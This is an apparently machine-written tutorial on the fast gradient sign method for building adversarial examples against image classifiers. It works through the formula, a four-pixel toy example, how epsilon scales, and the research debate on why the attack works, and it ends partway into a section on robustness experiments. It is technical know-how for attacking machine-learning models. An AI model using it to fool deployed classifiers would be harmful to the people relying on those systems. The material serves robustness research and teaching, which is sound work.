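# The fast gradient sign method at different perturbation strengths, on raw inputs and latent representations

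## How the fast gradient sign method makes an adversarial example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model is more likely to make an error. It moves every coordinate of the input (for an image, every pixel value) up or down by the same small amount, using the gradient of the model's training loss to choose each direction. This amount is called epsilon ($\epsilon$), or the perturbation strength. Researchers use FGSM to measure how easily a model can be made to fail by raising epsilon and recording how fast accuracy falls. Most apply it to the raw input, but some apply it to a latent representation, the numbers that a network computes internally from that input, where the same epsilon can mean something quite different.

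### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, a vector of numbers, and returns one of $k$ labels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A neural-network classifier computes a score for every label, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the most probable label. The "confidence" reported in papers is usually the probability of the returned label.

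Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the model does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Each training step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ to adjust the parameters. FGSM keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to $x$ instead. This gradient, $\nabla_x J$, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a step up this gradient as "undoing training".

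An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls an attack's output a "candidate adversarial image" because the network may still classify it correctly, which often happens with FGSM.

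FGSM is a white-box attack because computing $\nabla_x J$ requires the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Wiyatno and colleagues point out that assuming it tests a model against the worst case.

How slight is "slightly"? Write $r = x_{adv} - x$ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original. Three norms measure its size:

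- the L-infinity norm, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$, is the largest change to any one coordinate;
- the L2 norm, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, is the ordinary Euclidean length;
- the L1 norm, $\|r\|_1 = \sum_i |r_i|$, is the total of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

FGSM limits the perturbation's L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Changing a million values by a tiny amount gives the same norm as changing one value by that amount, and much of the later discussion of epsilon follows from this.

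A network computes its answer layer by layer, and we can split it in two at any layer. The encoder is everything before the split, the latent representation is the vector of activations at the split, and the head is everything after it, which turns the latent representation into a prediction. Szegedy and colleagues write $\phi(x)$ for the activations of a layer, so if $g$ is the head, the whole classifier is $g(\phi(x))$. In one of their experiments, the encoder was a network of about a billion parameters trained without labels on about ten million YouTube images. They kept this encoder fixed and trained a separate head on its last-layer features to recognise cars.

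### From an optimiser to a single gradient

People manipulated inputs to get past classifiers well before deep learning. Kurakin and colleagues trace the problem back to work from 2004, and Wiyatno and colleagues mention an early case study of attacks on a spam filter. Szegedy and colleagues brought it to deep networks, and they treated it as a problem of finding the smallest change that works. Given an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the perturbation $r$ that

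$$\text{minimises } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x + r \in [0,1]^m ,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $m$ the number of pixel values. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$ instead, a weighted sum of the size of the perturbation and the loss for the wrong label. For a given weight $c$ they ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that evaluates the gradient again and again, and then they searched over $c$ until the result landed in class $l$. On every network and every sample they tried, this produced an altered image that was hard to tell from the original. In one of their figures, for the image classifier AlexNet, all of the altered photographs come out as "ostrich".

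This optimisation was slow, however. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried to improve networks by training them on adversarial examples, which requires fresh examples throughout training and a full optimisation for each one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) judged the procedure impractical for this reason, and in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* they replaced the optimiser with one gradient computation.

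The L-BFGS attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a fixed outcome, whereas FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation and doesn't guarantee the outcome. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists two differences between the methods: FGSM uses the L-infinity norm where L-BFGS uses L2, and it is designed for speed rather than for very close adversarial examples. An FGSM result at a given epsilon is therefore a poor estimate of how small a successful perturbation could be. One can rerun the attack with smaller and smaller values of epsilon until it stops working, but Wiyatno and colleagues note that this searches along only one direction.

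### The formula on four pixels

In full, the method is

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$ if it is positive, $-1$ if it is negative and 0 if it is exactly zero.

Take a toy image of four grey pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with values 0.40, 0.55, 0.98 and 0.30, and a toy classifier that separates cats from dogs. The classifier computes the score

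$$s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 + 2x_4 + 0.6$$

and gives "cat" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The correct label is "cat", and epsilon is 0.1.

The forward pass runs the image through the model. The score is 0.32, so $p$ is 0.579, the answer is "cat", and the loss $-\log p$ is 0.546. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the input. This is the same backpropagation used in training, except that it continues past the first layer to the pixels. For this model, the gradient at pixel $i$ is $(p-1)$ times the pixel's weight in the score, or $-0.421$ times the weight. The fifth column below shows the image after adding epsilon times the sign of the gradient. The last column shows the clipped image, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1.

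| Pixel | Original | Gradient | Sign | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −1.262 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.55 | +0.841 | +1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.98 | +0.421 | +1 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.841 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The new score is −0.40, the probability of "cat" is 0.401, and the classifier answers "dog". The loss has risen from 0.546 to 0.913.

The gradient at pixel 1 is three times the gradient at pixel 3, but the method gives both a step of 0.1 because it uses only the gradient's sign. The next section shows why this is the best choice when every coordinate has the same limit. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used collection of attack code, gives the FGSM formula without the sign function. Taken literally, that formula describes a different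 attack, which Wiyatno and colleagues list separately as the fast gradient value method. Its steps would be proportional to the gradient, so epsilon would no longer be the size of the change to each pixel.

Clipping limits the change to pixel 3, which had room to rise by only 0.02. Without clipping, the score would have fallen to −0.48 instead of −0.40, but pixel 3 would have reached 1.08, which is outside the valid brightness range. The clipped perturbation is $(-0.10, 0.10, 0.02, -0.10)$, with an L-infinity norm of 0.10, an L2 norm of about 0.174 and an L1 norm of 0.32. The unclipped one has norms of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Clipping can therefore reduce the total change while leaving the L-infinity norm at epsilon. The reduction is large on some data, such as MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or background, at one end of the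 brightness range or the other, and clipping removes every step that would take such a pixel outside the range.

The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues does not clip the adversarial example to the valid input range. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes that range as a constraint in the attacker's problem, and the cleverhans library makes clipping optional. Two FGSM results with the same epsilon on the same model can therefore differ solely because of how clipping was handled.

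With epsilon at 0.03, the same procedure gives the toy image a score of 0.09 and a "cat" probability of 0.522. The loss has risen, but the model still classifies the image correctly. As Wiyatno and colleagues note, a rise in loss does not guarantee misclassification. It moves the input towards the boundary between two labels, but the input may not cross it. A larger epsilon makes a crossing more likely, as Papernot and colleagues observe, and also makes the change easier for a person to see.

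### Aiming at a chosen label

The attacker may want a particular wrong answer, say label $t$. The targeted form of FGSM puts $t$ in place of the correct label and flips the sign of the step:

$$x_{adv} = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\big).$$

The sign is negative because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, and a low loss for label $t$ means that the model considers $t$ probable. With only two labels, the two forms are equivalent. In the toy example, lowering the loss for "dog" moves each pixel in the same direction as raising the loss for "cat". With a thousand labels they usually differ, because the changes that raise the loss for the correct label fastest may not be the ones that lower the loss for $t$ fastest. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives only the targeted form and calls it the fast gradient sign method, so a reader comparing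 formulas across papers has to check which label goes into the loss before comparing signs.

Kurakin and colleagues target either a random label or the label that the model considers least likely for the image. The least likely label makes for a harder and more informative test, because the attack must make the model mistake a dog, for example, for something as different as an aeroplane. An untargeted attack can succeed merely by making the model confuse a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, since the two breeds are separate classes in ImageNet, the large photograph collection they used.

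The untargeted form can use either the correct label or the model's own top prediction. Someone who attacks a photograph from outside a test set may not know the correct label, and can use the prediction instead. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the prediction in evaluations too, because a perturbation built from the correct label can carry information about that label, and a model trained on such perturbations may learn to use that information.

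### What a given epsilon means

Epsilon is in the same units as the input, and image classifiers use at least three scales for pixel values. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most software divides by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. Many models then standardise the values by subtracting a mean $\mu$ from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$.

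Kurakin and colleagues always state epsilon on the scale from 0 to 255. A common value in the literature is 8, which authors tend to write as 8/255, or about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. Standardising changes the number again, because the standardised value is $z = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. When $x$ moves by epsilon, the mean cancels out and $z$ moves by $\epsilon/\sigma$. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, gives standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the red, green and blue channels of its ImageNet models. The same change of 8 levels then has the following values.

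| Scale | Valid range | Epsilon for 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| File values | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Divided by 255 | 0 to 1 | 0.031 |
| Standardised, mean 0.5 and deviation 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0.063 |
| PyTorch ImageNet, red | −2.12 to 2.25 | 0.137 |
| PyTorch ImageNet, green | −2.04 to 2.43 | 0.140 |
| PyTorch ImageNet, blue | −1.80 to 2.64 | 0.139 |

Since $\sigma$ is positive, standardising never changes the sign of the gradient, so FGSM picks the same directions on either scale. Only the length of the step can differ. Applying a paper's epsilon of 0.031 directly to standardised ImageNet inputs moves each pixel by about 1.8 levels instead of 8, which makes the model look far more robust than it is. The clipping limits also have to change with the scale.

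A tutorial for Captum, a library for analysing models, shows how easily the scales get mixed up. The model under attack is a small classifier whose inputs run from −1 to 1. The FGSM example uses a standardised image and an epsilon of 0.16, which is 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 levels. The next example, an attack that takes several smaller steps, uses the original image, with values from 0 to 1, and a limit of 0.13. That limit means 33 levels if it is read on the scale from 0 to 1, but 17 if it is read on the scale from −1 to 1.

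An epsilon also does not carry over from one dataset to another. Goodfellow and colleagues use 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 levels, and justify it by noting that each pixel only records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they use 0.1, but they had preprocessed those inputs to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The step is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

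### The panda

The best-known demonstration of FGSM uses a single photograph, which GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the sign of the gradient, multiplied it by 0.007 and added it to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a human viewer. The figure in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also shows the pattern of signs by itself, greatly amplified, which GoogLeNet labelled "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

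The caption equates 0.007 with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, a single level, "after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers". On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.007 would be almost two of the 255 levels. The caption gives no conversion formula, but if one level is about 0.007, the range from black to white must be a little under two units. A scale from −1 to 1 roughly fits, since one level there is 2/255, or about 0.0078.

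In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post that answers misconceptions about the subject, Goodfellow adds that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that enter the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit picture in the paper. This does not quite match the caption, because a shift of one full level would change an 8-bit value to an adjacent one. Either way, the perturbation is at the limit of what an image file can store, and saving the altered panda as an 8-bit picture might erase some or all of the perturbation. An attacker working at that strength has to feed numbers straight into the model.

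## Why one signed step works and what epsilon scales

Taking a step of the same size at every pixel is the best choice under an L-infinity limit, provided that the loss rises linearly over the length of the step. This holds even though the same movement raises the loss more at a pixel with a steep gradient than at one with a shallow gradient. Researchers still disagree about how well real networks meet the linearity condition.

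### The best step inside a box

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the original input. For a small perturbation $r$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+r) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i .$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while keeping every $|r_i|$ at or below $\epsilon$. This limit applies to each coordinate separately, so moving one pixel uses up nothing that another pixel could have had, and the attacker can treat them one at a time. The largest possible value of $g_i r_i$ is $\epsilon |g_i|$, at $r_i = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i)$. Adding up the coordinates gives the FGSM perturbation and its predicted gain:

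$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \sum_i g_i r_i = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

To first order, the step increases the loss by epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient, which depends only on the model and the input. Under this approximation, if the same epsilon increases two models' losses by different amounts, the cause is a difference in the L1 norms of their gradients.

If the limit were on the L2 norm, it would apply to all the pixels jointly, and the best step would follow the gradient $g$ itself, changing pixels with large gradients more than those with small ones. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) gives the general rule that the best attack of size $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_q$ to first order, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. FGSM is the case $p = \infty$,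 $q = 1$.

For logistic regression, the kind of two-label model in the toy example, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and score $w^\top x + b$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w^\top x + b)})$, which depends on the input only through the score. No perturbation in the box can lower $y(w^\top x + b)$ by more than $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, and FGSM lowers it by exactly that much. The worst-case loss is therefore

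$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x + b)}\big).$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* prints this formula with an extra factor of $y$ on $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, which gives the right sign only when $y = +1$. The toy weights 3, −2, −1 and 2 have an L1 norm of 8, so an epsilon of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.8, from 0.32 to −0.48 before clipping. With three or more labels, the guarantee fails even for a linear model, because each label has its own weight vector and one perturbation usually cannot align with all of them.

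### When a larger epsilon leaves the line

The toy classifier's score follows a straight line, but its loss doesn't. The gradient has an L1 norm of 3.365, so the linear formula predicts a rise of 0.337 at epsilon 0.1. The unclipped step actually raises the loss by 0.416. The next term of the expansion accounts for nearly all of the difference. With $s = \text{sign}(g)$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

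$$J(x + \epsilon s) = J(x) + \epsilon \|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \, s^\top H s + \dots$$

The quantity $s^\top H s$ measures how the loss curves along the FGSM direction. It is 15.6 in the toy example, so the second-order term adds 0.078 and brings the prediction to 0.415.

Doubling epsilon doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The two terms are the same size at $\epsilon = 2\|g\|_1 / |s^\top H s|$, about 0.43 in the toy example, and the linear approximation is accurate only well below that value. Positive curvature, as in the toy example, makes FGSM stronger than the linear approximation predicts. With negative curvature, the loss rises ever more slowly, peaks near $\epsilon = \|g\|_1 / |s^\top H s|$ and then falls. A model can therefore do better against FGSM at a large epsilon than at a moderate one without being any safer. Some training methods produce this kind of curvature.

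Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and the slope jumps at the border between one region and the next. Second derivatives taken at a single point miss those jumps. The full account of the gain is an integral along the path of the step,

$$J(x + \epsilon s) - J(x) = \int_0^\epsilon s^\top \nabla_x J(x + t s)\, dt ,$$

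and the first-order formula assumes that the integrand keeps its starting value, $\|g\|_1$, all the way.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the first-order term is enough in practice. They trained many networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with several training methods, then attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while keeping the total change within epsilon. When they plotted vulnerability against average gradient size, the networks fell on nearly the same curve whatever the training method. This is good evidence that large gradients cause much of the vulnerability, but epsilon was only 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. At the common setting of 8 levels, the second-order term is about six times as large relative to the first.

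### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a change too small to see can move a score far enough to matter because the input has many dimensions. If a linear unit has $n$ weights whose average absolute size is $m$, then $\|w\|_1 = mn$, and a signed step of size epsilon changes the unit's activation by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the activation therefore grows with $n$, while the largest change to any one input stays at epsilon.

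Suppose the input is an MNIST digit with $n = 784$ pixels, every weight is $+0.02$ or $-0.02$, and the score is 2, on the correct side of a boundary at 0. The L1 norm of the weights is then 15.68. The table ignores clipping. Its fourth column is for random noise that independently moves each pixel up or down by epsilon with equal probability.

| Epsilon | FGSM shift | Score afterwards | Standard deviation of the shift under random noise | L2 size of the step |
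|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.056 | 2.8 |
| 0.128 | 2.01 | −0.01 | 0.072 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 3.92 | −1.92 | 0.14 | 7.0 |

The label flips at an epsilon of $2/15.68$, or about 0.128. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same reasoning to construct an adversarial example for any linear classifier without a bias term. It steps against the score along $\text{sign}(w)$ by $2|w^\top x| / \|w\|_1$ per coordinate. This is twice the distance needed to reach the boundary, so it reverses the score's sign and keeps its size. Here, an epsilon of about 0.255 would turn the score from 2 to −2.

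Random noise that moves every pixel as far as FGSM does has the same L2 size, but its effects mostly cancel. The shift averages zero, and its standard deviation is $\epsilon \|w\|_2 = \epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times smaller than the FGSM shift. Even at epsilon 0.25, a flip would need a shift of more than 14 standard deviations. When the weights differ in size, the ratio is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is about 22 for 784 normally distributed weights and at most $\sqrt{n}$ for any weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this cancellation to explain why training a network on noisy images gave it almost no protection from FGSM.

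The last column gives the step's L2 length, $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, because each of the $n$ coordinates contributes $\epsilon^2$ to the squared length. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a step of 8 levels out of 255 has an L2 length of about 12, while changing a single pixel value across its full range has a length of 1. An FGSM perturbation is therefore not small by this measure. In the notation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon_\infty$ in $d$ dimensions corresponds to an $L_p$ limit of $\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$.

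### Three steps with one nominal epsilon

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compares three single-step attacks. All three start from the same gradient and multiply by the same epsilon, but normalise the gradient differently. For each attack, the table gives the sizes, the first-order gain $g^\top r$, and the rise in loss the formula predicts for the toy image at epsilon 0.1.

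| Perturbation | Largest change | L2 size | First-order gain | Toy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \sqrt{n}$ | $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert_1$ | 0.337 |
| $\epsilon g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert_\infty / \lVert g\rVert_2$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert_2$ | 0.178 |
| $\epsilon g / \lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert_2 / \lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | $\epsilon \lVert g\rVert_2^2 / \lVert g\rVert_\infty$ | 0.252 |

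FGSM and the attack that divides by $\|g\|_\infty$ have the same largest change, but FGSM is at least as strong to first order. Since no entry of the gradient exceeds $\|g\|_\infty$ in absolute value,

$$\|g\|_2^2 = \sum_i |g_i|\,|g_i| \le \|g\|_\infty \sum_i |g_i| = \|g\|_\infty \|g\|_1 .$$

Dividing both sides by $\|g\|_\infty$ lets us compare the two gains. They are equal only if all the non-zero entries have the same absolute size. Otherwise, the attack that divides by $\|g\|_\infty$ moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full epsilon, and moves the others by less. If the gradient has 784 normally distributed entries, the largest is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, and FGSM's gain is then about 2.7 times that of this attack and about 22 times that of the attack that divides by $\|g\|_2$. Ismalej and colleagues call the attack that divides by $\|g\|_\infty$ the "$\ell_\infty$-bounded"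 one. At the same nominal epsilon, it lowered their undefended network's accuracy by 0.055, compared with 0.232 for FGSM.

FGSM beats the L2-normalised step only because its perturbation is $\sqrt{n}$ times as long at the same nominal epsilon. If both perturbations have L2 length $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, the step along the gradient increases the loss by $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2$ to first order, which is at least as large as FGSM's increase of $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. Any comparison of the two attacks' strength therefore needs to specify which norm is held equal.

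Attacks called FGSM don't all measure epsilon in the same norm. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) reports results for an "$\ell^2$-FGSM" attack with a strength of 0.3. An L2 length of 0.3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image in three colours, changes each value by less than 0.001. Changing every pixel value by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would grossly distort the image. A reader who sees only "FGSM" and "0.3" could therefore misjudge the strength of the attack by a factor of several hundred.

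### Tracing epsilon on one digit

The dimension argument concerns linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues extended it to deep networks, arguing that they are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. This became known as the linear explanation. They pointed out that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had previously suspected that extreme nonlinearity was the cause.

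They illustrated the point by moving one MNIST image, a handwritten 4, along the FGSM direction and feeding the results to a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. They plotted the network's score for each digit, before conversion to probabilities, as epsilon varied from negative to positive values. The plots had conspicuously straight segments. The network recognised the 4 only in a narrow range of epsilon around zero. Further out, it gave the same wrong labels over wide ranges of epsilon, with increasingly extreme scores.

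A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight stretches in the figure are expected, but their length is interesting, and so is the width of the ranges of epsilon that give a wrong label. The errors are continuous within these ranges, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters more than the exact point. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, like the rational numbers among the reals, in which case a search along a line would find brief errors surrounded by correct answers. However, the figure covers only one image and one network, and at the larger values of epsilon the picture no longer resembles a digit.

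Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why different models make the same mistakes. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models: softmax regression, which is linear, and a radial basis function network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored centre. On images that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The linear explanation implies such a difference, although they acknowledge that it does not account for all of the maxout network's errors.

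### Image size and the margin

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that designers normally give a unit's starting weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, $n$, to stop signals from exploding as they pass through the layers. The typical weight size $m$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift $\epsilon m n$ grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. Going from 784 inputs to the 150,528 of a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the shift at epsilon 0.1 would rise from 1.57 to about 22. If weights kept their size as images grew, it would rise to about 301, and large images would be far more fragile.

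They proved that the same $\sqrt{d}$ growth holds for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. The proof covers networks at initialisation, with independent random weights, and excludes residual networks, whose shortcut connections break its assumptions. To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with about the same number of parameters at each size. The L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability to PGD rose with it, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Training on PGD examples weakened this dependence and, at high enough strength, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

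Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already run a similar test on a linear model and found no such effect. They object that the dimension argument leaves out the original activation $w^\top x$. If pixels and weights keep the same distributions as the image grows, this activation also grows in proportion to $n$, so the shift stays the same fraction of it. They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s, one on ordinary MNIST digits and one on digits enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took an epsilon of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. These are L2 lengths, because Tanay and Griffin use the L2-normalized step, and they amount to about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

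They also construct two classes of images that a linear model can separate without having any adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained model has weights near zero on the left and near one on the right. By the dimension argument, a signed step shifts its score by $5{,}000\,\epsilon$. But the scores of black and white images also differ by 5,000, so each is 2,500 from the boundary and a flip takes an epsilon of 0.5. A step that large turns the right half mid-grey, and a person would also hesitate to classify the result.

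This objection is right about linear models in general. The epsilon that flips a label is the margin divided by $\|w\|_1$, and the dimension argument covers only $\|w\|_1$. The MNIST example above flips at 0.128 because it assumes a margin of 2. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a linear model "can have" adversarial examples in high dimensions, which remains true, but we can't tell from dimension alone which models will.

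Enlarging the images left a linear model about as vulnerable as before but made ordinarily trained deep networks more vulnerable. This is plausibly because the linear model's weights on the enlarged digits look like an enlarged version of its old weights, so its margin and the worst-case shift in its scores grow together. An untrained deep network's weights are random and have no such relation to the image. They keep the scores about the same size as the image grows, while the worst-case shift increases. Evidence from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggests that ordinary training does not undo this.

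Tanay and Griffin doubt that one explanation covers both linear models and GoogLeNet. The perturbations that fool a linear model on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are faint, fine-grained and meaningless to a viewer. In their own account, adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes lies close to the data. Images occupy a small part of the space of all possible inputs, and a boundary can tilt towards them, without reducing accuracy, along directions in which they hardly vary. Strong regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions during training, limits the tilt. The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so extending the account to deep networks is also a conjecture.

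### Linearity measured along the FGSM line

The networks tested in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) were not strictly linear between an image and its adversarial version. Sotoudeh and Thakur developed an algorithm that finds every point on a line where a piecewise-linear network changes slope, and ran it from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. Each line would lie in one linear piece if the linear explanation held strictly, but the lines crossed many. In an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction, although for about a quarter of the lines it had no more than the random direction.

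Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the argument doesn't require strict linearity, since a hundred linear pieces with almost the same slope would work as well as one. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path of the perturbation and found an average error above 250%. They conclude that the tangent plane, the linear approximation FGSM relies on, describes the network poorly over these distances.

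That is strong evidence against using $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ to predict how much the loss will rise. It explains less about why FGSM still succeeds. The error compares whole gradients, but the integral for the gain includes only each gradient's slope along $s$. The gradient can change greatly in other directions without weakening the attack, as long as the slope along $s$ stays mostly positive.

They also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary networks for the same change in the input, so the trained networks were more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". A linear function with small slopes is robust, so the size of the gradient seems a more likely cause of adversarial vulnerability than linearity itself.

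### Patterns in the data as a rival explanation

None of this explains why a trained network has large gradients in directions that mean nothing to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute these gradients to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and a useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse the correlation. Training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the label, including faint patterns that people don't notice, which an attacker can then alter.

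Their main experiment tests whether such patterns predict anything. They took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It scored 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

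So adversarial perturbations can carry real information about the classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only exploit accidents of high-dimensional arithmetic. The experiment therefore challenges the linear explanation as a complete account. The derivation of FGSM holds either way, because it doesn't depend on where the gradient comes from.

Other researchers dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves allow for other causes, and cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built to avoid using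 non-robust features.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often each kind of adversarial example occurs, and found that it depends on epsilon. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changes the copies' output, it has probably altered a pattern that any such network would learn. If the copies' output barely changes, the weakness is specific to the attacked network, and they call the example an adversarial bug. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks at 3/255 were bugs by their loosest criterion. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. These were targeted PGD attacks of 100 steps, so the percentages may differ for FGSM, but they suggest that two points on a plot of accuracy against epsilon can reflect different weaknesses. The epsilon at which bugs become rare also varies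 between models. In a network trained on adversarial examples, bugs still made up 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255, and their share fell to a few per cent only at 32/255.

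## Experiments on raw inputs at several perturbation strengths

A robustness curve plots a model's accuracy under attack against epsilon. To draw one with FGSM, researchers fix the parameters of one or more trained models and choose a set of test images and a grid of epsilon values that includes zero. The sign of the gradient doesn't depend on epsilon, so they compute it once for each model and image and reuse it for the whole grid, whereas they would have to rerun PGD at every epsilon. At each epsilon, they record whether the model classifies the image correctly. For each model, a grid of ten values above zero takes one backward pass and eleven forward passes per image.

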